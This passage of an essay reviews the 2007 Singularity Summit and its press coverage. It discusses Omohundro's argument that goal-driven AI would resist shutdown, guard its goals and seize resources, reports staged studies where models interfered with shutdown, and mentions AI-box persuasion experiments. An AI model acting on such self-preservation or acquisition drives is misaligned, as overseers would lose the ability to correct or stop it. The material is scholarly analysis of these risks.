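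To explain the self-preservation drive, Omohundro used a chess program whose utility function counts the games it wins. Suppose it expects to win 600 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. A plan to resist that meant winning 100 fewer games would still leave it with 500 wins, so a program that can see such a plan will carry it out, even if nobody programmed in a fear of death. The same reasoning protects the utility function itself. If the owner changed the program's goal to winning at draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, which is a bad result by its present goal. Omohundro expected these systems to store copies of their utility functions in safe places.

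He added the condition that agents follow the drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to". A designer could therefore give the chess program points for letting people switch it off, but it is difficult to choose how many. If the program gets 300 points, it still scores higher by resisting, but if it gets 900, it scores higher when switched off and so gains by provoking somebody into pressing the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI worked on this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) but didn't fully solve it.

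The acquisition drive leads to most of the frightening scenarios. More matter and energy help with nearly any goal, and most of both are in space, so Omohundro's chess machine might try to build a spaceship. He feared that the first three drives together would produce something that people would regard as an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He also suggested a defence for weaker systems, which he called energy encryption. A weak system would scramble its store of energy so that only it could unscramble it, and throw away the key if a stronger system attacked. The stronger system would then do better to trade. This would not deter an attacker that sought the space rather than the energy.

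Omohundro hoped that the fourth drive, creativity, would lead to more human behavior, because a search for new ways to increase utility could produce music, love or poetry. This is the least convincing part of the talk. A chess program will search for new ideas about chess, but it would write poetry only if that helped it win games.

### Does the argument hold?

Philosophers have attacked the theorem more than any other step. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility, because it may have no preference between some options. Suppose an agent can't rank Berkeley against San Francisco, and still can't after somebody adds a $50 parking fine to San Francisco. (If it thought the two cities equally good, the fine would make it prefer Berkeley.) A trader could get this agent to swap San Francisco for Berkeley, and then Berkeley for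 San Francisco with the fine, which is worse than what it started with. But the agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then loses nothing, but no utility function describes it, because Berkeley would need the same score as San Francisco both with and without the fine.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied the same year that such an agent has a reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences. It might refuse two trades that each gain a lot by one of its standards and lose a little by another, even though making both trades would leave it better off by both standards. A self-improving system that noticed this would want to change. I think the reply shows some pressure towards maximising expected utility, but Thornley is right that the "must" in Omohundro's theorem is too strong.

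The AI researcher Rohin Shah also pointed out in 2018 that the theorem proves less than it seems to. Somebody who drives round the Bay forever is maximising utility if that is what he values, so an agent can satisfy the theorem and have no interest in spaceships.

The drives Omohundro describes don't depend on the theorem. Even if the chess program isn't perfectly rational, it will resist being switched off if it has a lasting goal, understands that being switched off would frustrate that goal, and can do something about it. The main question is whether developers will build systems with long-term goals about the world, and they have obvious commercial reasons to do so.

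The argument became one of the summit's most influential. Omohundro published a version as *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals, and this usually includes staying switched on. In staged scenarios in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. How often they did so varied greatly with the model and the wording of its instructions.

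### What would the ancient Greeks have built?

Omohundro proposed choosing an AI's utility function very carefully, because the system would pursue the goal it was given even if its designers had meant something else. He compared the job to writing the American constitution, and wanted people from outside technology to help. He cited Bhutan, which measures gross national happiness, as a model. Bailey wasn't reassured, and doubted that a relentless maximiser would be friendly to people who are less than perfectly efficient.

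Yudkowsky's second talk, "The Challenge of Friendly AI", also dealt with how to choose goals that would make an AI benefit people. According to Bailey, he asked the audience to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have tried to give their AIs. Bailey concluded that such machines would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

Omohundro's second drive makes this much worse. A Greek lawgiver could die or lose an argument, but an AI that guards its utility function would keep enforcing Greek values indefinitely. Putting in the values of 2007 wouldn't solve the problem, since the Greeks were also confident in theirs. The example is a little unfair to the Greeks, because Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was against nature. But this supports Yudkowsky's point, because the better view was already available and a programmer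 who followed the majority would have left it out.

Yudkowsky had already suggested an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which was that the AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An AI built this way in ancient Athens might or might not have worked out that better-informed Athenians would free their slaves. The proposal relies on people's wishes converging as they learn more, and the programmers still have to decide what counts as learning more rather than just changing one's mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later framed the problem, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by asking what strategy you would want Archimedes to follow in building a superintelligence if you couldn't tell him which of his values were wrong.

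Getting any chosen values into a machine is also an engineering problem. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a short post from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences such as "make people happy" can't describe a Friendly AI's values, and that testing isn't enough to guarantee that the AI has the intended values. An AI told to make people happy might, for example, satisfy the instruction by drugging everybody. Testing is limited because a weak system and a powerful one have different options, so good behaviour from the weak one is limited evidence of how the powerful one would behave.

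Yudkowsky therefore wanted a proof that an AI would stay friendly however much it changed itself. *Open Source AI*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, describes Yudkowsky's argument with the AI researcher Shane Legg. Legg produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard objected that intentions also have to run on physical machinery, so the same limit applies. He's right that no proof about a program can rule out a faulty chip. But a proof that holds as long as the hardware works would still be very useful, and much more than anyone has now.

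### A conscience, or computable ethics?

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, thought fixed rules were hopeless. His Sunday morning talk discussed Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) reports his objection that Asimov's robots had the laws wired into their circuits and didn't improve themselves, whereas real AIs would be software and, he hoped, would improve themselves. A lawmaker can't foresee the world in which such a machine will act. Hall compared writing laws for one to expecting Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, to write laws that covered the fraud at the energy company Enron.

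Bailey checked and found that Hammurabi's code did cover fraud. Rule 265 makes a herdsman who files false returns on his flock pay the owner ten times the loss. I think this still supports Hall, because somebody has to see that a trader with hidden debts resembles a herdsman with missing sheep. Hall wanted to build that kind of judgement, which he called a conscience, and said that people had long experience of instilling one by raising children.

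Hall's own four laws were that a robot should understand as much as possible, be open source, be "economically sentient", and follow the Boy Scout Law, which includes being trustworthy, kind and thrifty. Under the first law, he added that a robot should understand what Singularity News calls "mimetic evolution" and traces to Aristotle. Hall almost certainly said "memetic", which refers to ideas that spread and compete as genes do. That fits another rule Bailey heard from him, that ideas should compete and bodies should cooperate.

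Hall based his case for open source on an analogy with companies. He said the economist Robin Hanson had pointed out to him that people already live among superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and have survived. Part of the reason is that outsiders audit corporations' books. Hall expected management software to run most corporations by 2050, with "make a profit" as its first law, so he wanted auditors to be able to inspect a machine's motives too.

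The analogy has two weaknesses. Auditors can check money because it is counted and recorded. Motives are harder to check, particularly in today's AI, where someone can download an open model and still not know what it will do. Corporations also depend on employees, who can refuse orders or call the police. A company run entirely by software would lack that safeguard.

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, was more willing to write ethics into code. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* records him asking how to make ethics computable. Broadly, a programmer can start from a moral theory, such as doing whatever produces the most good or never breaking certain duties, and turn it into instructions. Or the machine can acquire its morals from the bottom up. In a published lecture on what he called machine morality, Wallach (2007) listed evolution, child development and an engineer's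 ordinary fine-tuning as models for the bottom-up approach. He noted that it's difficult to evolve any complex agent inside a computer.

Wallach thought machines might have one moral advantage, because they have no nervous system for emotions to hijack. But BioEdge's *IS YOUR TOASTER A MORAL AGENT?* adds that he expected good moral agents to need emotions, empathy and an understanding of other minds, which he thought would be extremely hard to program. He also warned that brain science could be missing large pieces, such as the role of the glial cells that surround neurons.

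Hughes used the trolley problem to argue against relying on a single moral theory. He said 90 per cent of people would press a button to divert a train from five children towards one person, but 90 per cent wouldn't push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. A machine that only counted lives would push him. Hughes said he might want someone who reasoned that way as a soldier but wouldn't want to stand next to him on a bridge. He also didn't want a machine that could never lie.

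Wallach also predicted that a major catastrophe caused by autonomous computer systems was just a few years away and would force a debate on machine morality. The nearest match in that period is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe out close to a trillion dollars of American share value within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same afternoon, so "catastrophe" is a stretch. A better example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated control system pushed down the noses of two airliners in 2018 and 2019, causing crashes that killed 346 people. But those crashes came more than a decade after the talk, and people mostly debated the conduct of Boeing and its regulators rather than machine morality.

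### Hughes against the Singularitarians

Hughes agreed that AGI was likely and dangerous, but had three objections to how SIAI's supporters thought about it. One was that machine minds might be too alien for empathy. He had fed a pet gecko for ten years and never felt that they had communicated, although he said they shared 60 per cent of their DNA. He said an AI might run so fast that people would look like statues to it, and that it might try to talk to the New York Stock Exchange first.

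So far this looks wrong about communication, since language models learn from human writing and talk to people easily. The gecko is also a poor comparison because it isn't clever enough to understand Hughes, whereas a superintelligence could understand people very well without caring about them. The worry about empathy therefore remains, and Hughes wanted designers to make the capacity for empathy an explicit goal.

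He also argued that motives can drift because minds can edit them. His slide showed a robot that swears by Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, and then leaves to edit the entry. Omohundro had argued the opposite, that a rational system would strongly protect its goals. The two claims are compatible, because a system that values honour would keep that value, while one told to obey whatever a certain page contains would have a strong reason to rewrite the page. Goals can also change by accident before a system is capable enough to protect them.

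Hughes's third objection was that the movement had a millennialist bias. He said its members admitted that the singularity might be an apocalypse but still wanted to move ahead at full speed, trusting "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to make it friendly. He thought it was reasonable to fear nuclear war and work on arms control, but magical thinking to expect a few programmers to save the world. This is a fair criticism of the more cheerful speakers, such as Voss. It's less fair to Yudkowsky, who thought AI would be friendly only if somebody solved a very hard problem first. The resemblance to religious belief also doesn't show that the movement was wrong.

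Hughes discussed public policy more than any other speaker at the summit. He proposed that governments and security firms extend the networks that track computer viruses to detect self-willed software too. His example was the Storm worm, a network of hijacked computers that attacked researchers who examined it. He also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some 40 countries restrict exports of weapons and some advanced computing technology. He acknowledged that the main difficulty was that the police would need powerful AI of their own and might have little control over it.

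He also wanted people to enhance their own intelligence, so that they could compete with machines and keep human brains in the systems that control them. This would help only if AI improved slowly. Hughes mocked Singularitarians who expected AIs to "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds", but an AI that took five years would still get there before any enhancement that had to go through medical trials.

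A simpler proposal was to require a licence to own a dangerous AI, just as drivers need one because cars are dangerous. If only governments may own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own AI above a certain level, and the law might have to ban some kinds altogether. Bailey replied that governments can be psychopaths themselves, and that nobody could permanently stop people from building AI in secret. Some people would therefore evade licensing, but it could still be useful, since a delay of even ten years could matter a lot to people trying to solve the safety problem.

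Hughes thought that machines able to understand and meet the obligations of a democracy should have rights, including the right to own property and to vote. Barney Pell had told Saturday's panel that robots will have rights when they claim them. That test is too easy, since anybody can write a program that prints "I have rights". Hughes's test is better, but he didn't address the problem that a mind able to copy itself a million times could win an election with its copies' votes.

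He was also uneasy about forcing machines to put human interests before their own, because we don't show respect for other sentient minds that way. This objection applies to the central idea of Friendly AI. A defender could answer that creating a mind that is kind from the start is different from restraining one that wants something else, and that parents do nothing wrong when they try to raise kind children. But parents don't usually try to raise children who will always put others first.

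### Openness and the dilemma of power

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who ran the website Open the Future, wanted far more people involved. IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) reports that he argued for developing greater-than-human AI as open source. Omohundro endorsed his call for a wider discussion. When somebody challenged him on international cooperation, Cascio cited the Human Genome Project, which, by Hughes's account, set aside 5 per cent of its funding for ethical, legal and social questions.

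Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, coined the term "open source software" in 1998. Her interest in AI came partly from nanotechnology. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007), she wrote that experiments with real molecules are slow and expensive, and that software that could model them would greatly speed up the field. At the summit, she applied the open source idea to physical security, and Hughes understood her talk as a warning against top-down solutions that people wouldn't like. She later promoted "open source sensing", in which the public could inspect how detectors for dangerous materials work, so that security wouldn't require secret surveillance.

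Openness works well for sensors, because a detector still works when everyone understands it, but openness is riskier for AI. Hibbard argued, correctly, that many readers would find errors that a small team would miss. But publishing the design of a dangerous system also gives it to people who don't care about the errors. Cascio's proposal conflicts with Hughes's suggestion that only governments should own the most powerful systems. Which of them is right depends largely on whether honest mistakes and secret power are a greater danger than misuse by strangers.

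Charles Harper, of the John Templeton Foundation, doubted that people were ready for either. His "dilemma of power" was that science keeps creating new forms of power, while cultures don't easily develop the stewardship needed to use them well. Bailey answered that modern history suggests the opposite, since people were richer, freer and better educated than ever, and violence per head had been falling despite the horrors of the twentieth century. He added that governments with fairly crude technology caused most of the century's 262 million violent deaths. That number matches the political scientist R. J. Rummel's estimate of killings by governments alone, excluding deaths in battle, so the true total was higher.

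Bailey is right about the averages, but they don't refute Harper's argument. A world can get safer in most years and still run a small annual risk of something that kills nearly everyone. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a better than even chance of getting through 60 years without such a disaster, and its record would then look much like the one Bailey describes.

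## How did the press report the summit, and what record of it survives?

Bailey's article for *Reason* was the most detailed press report of the summit. Newspaper readers were more likely to see a short article from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies papers around the world. Both contain mistakes that readers can correct using the surviving recordings, transcripts and books.

### What the reporters chose to tell

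The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran a preview the day before the summit. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) asked why anyone should take AI seriously after its promoters had oversold it for so long. Thiel answered that "the pendulum has swung too far" and that people now underestimated it. Emerson admitted that general-purpose AI had proved elusive, but said that special-purpose AI was already part of everyday life, such as in search engines and video-game characters. These examples show that the field had produced something useful, but not that general AI was any closer, since a search engine can't learn to do another job.

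Abate told readers that Thiel was paying for part of the event. He also wrote that self-improving computers were "still decades away". His estimate was vaguer than the one Voss and Goertzel later gave the audience, that general AI could arrive within ten years, but it has proved more accurate.

The AP story was more dramatic. The version that Fox News published opens with a black hole, where the laws of physics stop making sense, and says that information technology is "hurtling" towards a similar point. It reports that Yudkowsky's greatest fear is that a brilliant inventor will create a self-improving but amoral AI that turns hostile. The word "hostile" makes the danger sound more like a film than necessary, because Omohundro's chess program would resist being switched off even without any hostility towards people.

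The story also quotes Brooks as saying "we and our world won't be us anymore". Corwin heard almost the same words, so the quotation is probably accurate, but the AP placed it directly after a warning that AI might do harm. Brooks was talking about people who had gradually acquired brain implants, and he thought this would be a good thing.

The critics in the AP story are all anonymous. They mock "singularists" for their obsession with "techno-salvation" and "techno-holocaust", or what "some wags" had called the "nerdocalypse", and say that the predictions owe as much to science fiction as to science. Norvig, who challenged the claim that progress was accelerating, would have been a better critic to quote, but he spoke on Sunday and the story describes Saturday's session.

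Editors changed the tone further. An engineering news site ran the AP story as *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007). China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) cut it to three paragraphs that, despite the headline, mention no danger.

Bailey covered ten speakers and argued seriously with most of them, which nobody else in the press did. He left out Brooks's keynote and Thiel's talk. The omission of Thiel's talk is a little surprising because the two men had met that weekend at the party in Thiel's house that launched the summit, as Bailey later wrote in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. Bailey ended his report by hoping that SIAI would create friendly AI first, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but he challenged the speakers more than the AP did.

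Dan Farber, editor of the technology news site ZDNet, interviewed Omohundro for a podcast before the summit and wrote up Norvig's talk as a story about Google. His colleague Chris Matyszczyk wrote about Omohundro's height, enthusiasm and "expensive leather jacket". Omohundro quoted the passage on his website and said it had amused him.

### How many people came?

| Source | Figure | Date of the report |
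|---|---|---|
| Abate | More than 700 expected | 7 September |
| AP | "Hundreds" | 9 September |
| Bailey | About 600 | 11 September |
| Omohundro | About 1,000, including over 40 media outlets | 1 October |

The theatre seats a little under 1,000, so Omohundro's figure would mean it was full. The figure could instead be the number of different people who came over the two days. But if 600 people came each day, a total of 1,000 would mean that only 200 attended both days, which seems unlikely because one ticket covered the whole weekend.

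The true number was probably between 600 and 800. Omohundro wrote three weeks later and, as a member of SIAI's advisory board, had more reason than Bailey to round up. The count of 40 media outlets is also less impressive than it sounds, because many publications that covered the summit reprinted the AP's report.

The coverage reached some new people, as Emerson had hoped. *Singular Mind Reading* (2007) was written by a blogger who had never heard of the institute before the summit.

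### The worm and the wrong date

The largest factual error in Bailey's report concerns the Storm worm, the network of hijacked computers that Hughes cited as a warning. Bailey wrote that it had infected "over 50 million computers". According to the transcript, Hughes said "up to two million machines", and said that 56 million infected messages crossed the internet on the worst day.

Bailey more likely took his number from a news story than mixed up machines and messages. Two days before the summit, Gaudin (2007) reported in *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* that the security company MessageLabs saw about 2 million of the worm's computers sending spam on any given day. Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs suspected that the whole network might include as many as 50 million computers. He also said that it outclassed all 500 of the world's top supercomputers, a comparison very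 similar to the one in Bailey's report.

Sergeant's guess was high even by his own reasoning. He thought the network usually ran at about 10 per cent of capacity, which would imply about 20 million computers. An expert at another company, Postini, estimated 1 to 2 million. Bailey therefore reported the highest available guess as fact. Hughes was closer, but he slightly misstated the number of messages, which Gaudin gave as 57 million.

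The AP's worst error was to say that Kurzweil had set a date for the singularity, "2029". In his 2005 book, that is his date for a machine that can pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people can't tell it from a human. He put the singularity at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second.
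2. By the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second, and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add 10^26, as much as all of humanity.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26. Each year's new machines will then add a billion times as much as humanity has.

Kurzweil considered calling the second stage the singularity but decided against it because he thought it wouldn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he never explains why the threshold should be a billion times humanity's intelligence rather than, say, ten times. This is a good objection, and it makes the AP's mistake more understandable. By SIAI's looser definition, the singularity might well come soon after a machine matches people in 2029, but 2029 wasn't Kurzweil's date for the singularity.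 Bailey correctly reported the dates as before 2030 for AI and before 2050 for the singularity.

The AP made two smaller mistakes. It credited Gordon Moore with predicting in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, but he originally predicted a doubling every year and changed it to every two years in 1975. It also called Kurzweil "director of the Singularity Institute", which sounds as if he ran it, when he only sat on the board.

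Bailey's account of Adams's talk is more subtly misleading. He wrote that Adams defined superstitions as false patterns that a learner should aggressively forget. But Adams's title called superstition an "essential", and in Corwin's fuller account, forming such beliefs mattered as much as discarding them.

### What listeners and bloggers thought

People who attended the summit mostly judged it more kindly than people who only read about it. *Robots Are Going To Take Over the World* (2007) described the speakers as "surprisingly grounded"; its writer had expected science-fiction fans. Corwin, an engineer who went on Saturday, thought the event felt academic and the audience serious. On the Verve Project blog, *Singularity Summit 2007* reported no consensus on what a singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Its writer was pleased to see investors there, but one of the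 three "investment firms" named in the post, the John Templeton Foundation, is a charity that makes grants.

Corwin also had a serious reply to Yudkowsky, who had begged the audience to define "singularity". She objected that it mattered more to define "intelligence", since otherwise nobody could say what would grow in an "intelligence explosion". She doubted that general intelligence existed at all. Most people can tell red from blue, but very few can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, so even human abilities are uneven. This makes "smarter than human" ambiguous, because a machine could for a long time be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, though it doesn't rule out a machine that can do everything people do.

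The physicist Steve Hsu listened to the recordings in November and wrote in *Singularity summit* (2007) that he had enjoyed Omohundro, Jurvetson and Thiel. He found Thiel's investment advice "goofy", though, and called Brooks's talk "surprisingly lame". He thought the optimists were naive because most recent progress in AI seemed to come from faster chips rather than better algorithms. Yudkowsky had told the summit nearly the opposite, and neither man had carefully measured how much each contributed. Later events partly support Hsu. The neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 used ideas from the 1980s and became practical largely because of graphics chips and more data. But Hsu's point is a weak argument against optimism, since faster chips can still produce better AI.

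One of Hsu's readers called the summit a "wankathon". Another reported that computer scientists at Stanford had been unimpressed by a talk Omohundro gave there in October, because he couldn't say how he would solve the problems that had defeated earlier attempts at self-improving AI. This is a fair criticism of Omohundro's engineering, but it doesn't address his argument about drives.

In a single post, the science-fiction blogger goatchurch combined personal attacks on Brooks with an argument against his position. He called Brooks "Professor Panasonic", after the company that endowed his chair at MIT, and mocked his income, which was unfair given that Brooks had just proposed rules for armed robots. He also asked how robots wandering around with weapons differ from a minefield. The difference is large when a human decides when to fire, as with the armed Talon, but much smaller once robots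 choose their own targets. The comparison also gives reason to doubt Brooks's confidence in treaties, since the United States had refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

*Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (runamock, 2007), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, presented I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and drew 543 comments. The best criticism came from an anonymous commenter, who asked what would happen if the best machine you can design improves more slowly than you do.

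Suppose a designer with intelligence x can build a machine with intelligence of at most 50 + 0.6x. A human at 100 builds a machine at 110, which builds one at 116, which builds one at 119.6. Each gain is 60 per cent of the one before, so the series approaches 125 and never passes it. The first machine is smarter than its maker, as Good assumed, but there is no explosion. This is close to Yudkowsky's own condition for an explosion, that each improvement must lead to more than one other. A commenter called vertinox replied that people often outgrow their parents and teachers by learning for themselves. Learning would help only if it kept making the machine a better designer, without the same diminishing returns.

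Another user answered the anonymous commenter with a joke: "This is the Nerd Rapture, and heresy will not be tolerated!" Versions of this joke were common. Hsu began his post with the "Rapture for geeks", and the AP used "nerdocalypse", which The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* was still using in 2010. On the summit stage, Hughes spoke of the "techno-rapture of the nerds" as part of his argument about millennialist bias.

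In the Slashdot thread, a user called arcade also asked why anyone would give such a machine arms, legs or a network connection instead of just a screen. Somebody replied that con artists do plenty of harm through words alone, and pointed to experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Another user thought people would eventually choose to connect a machine confined to a screen because tools would make it so much more useful. Events have since supported the second reply, as companies now sell AI agents that browse the web and send email.

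### The recordings and transcripts

SIAI published the audio quickly. By 25 September, IEET had linked to a recording of Cascio's talk and to a video interview that an SIAI team had filmed with him the night before the summit. Omohundro promised on 1 October that edited video of the talks would follow soon, and his transcript post of 29 October linked to a video of his talk. SIAI had videos of the summit online by July 2008. A video of Thiel's talk was still available in 2017, when Axios directed readers to it and warned that its title gave the wrong year.

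Volunteers made the transcripts. Drew Reynolds transcribed Omohundro's talk, and a group called the People's Database Project transcribed Hughes's. Omohundro's transcript is especially useful because it includes his slides. Hughes's is harder to follow in places because he reads out jokes from pictures that the text doesn't show. Both are still available in full outside MIRI's site.

MIRI's archive page is the most complete guide to the surviving record. It has 25 entries for 2007, and all 20 talks, counting the Kurzweil dialogue, have a transcript link. Seventeen also have audio, all but the talks by Omohundro, Jacobstein and Adams. Omohundro's talk was recorded, though, because he linked to the audio himself in October 2007. The page marks no entry as having video.

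The page also contains two mistakes. It labels two discussions as the third panel, when the one with Hall, Thiel and Harper was the fourth. It also lists Peterson, Hughes and Yudkowsky as the speakers in "A dialogue with Ray Kurzweil". Those three formed the fifth panel, which was a separate item on the programme. The page has no entry for that panel, so it has probably merged the two. Another index credits "Superstition and Forgetfulness" to Wallach, but Corwin's detailed account of the talk and of IBM's Joshua Blue shows that the speaker was Adams.

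The biggest gap in the record is the panels, where speakers had to answer one another. MIRI links to audio for four of them but has no transcripts, so readers can follow the discussion between Thiel, Hall and Harper only by listening to the recording.
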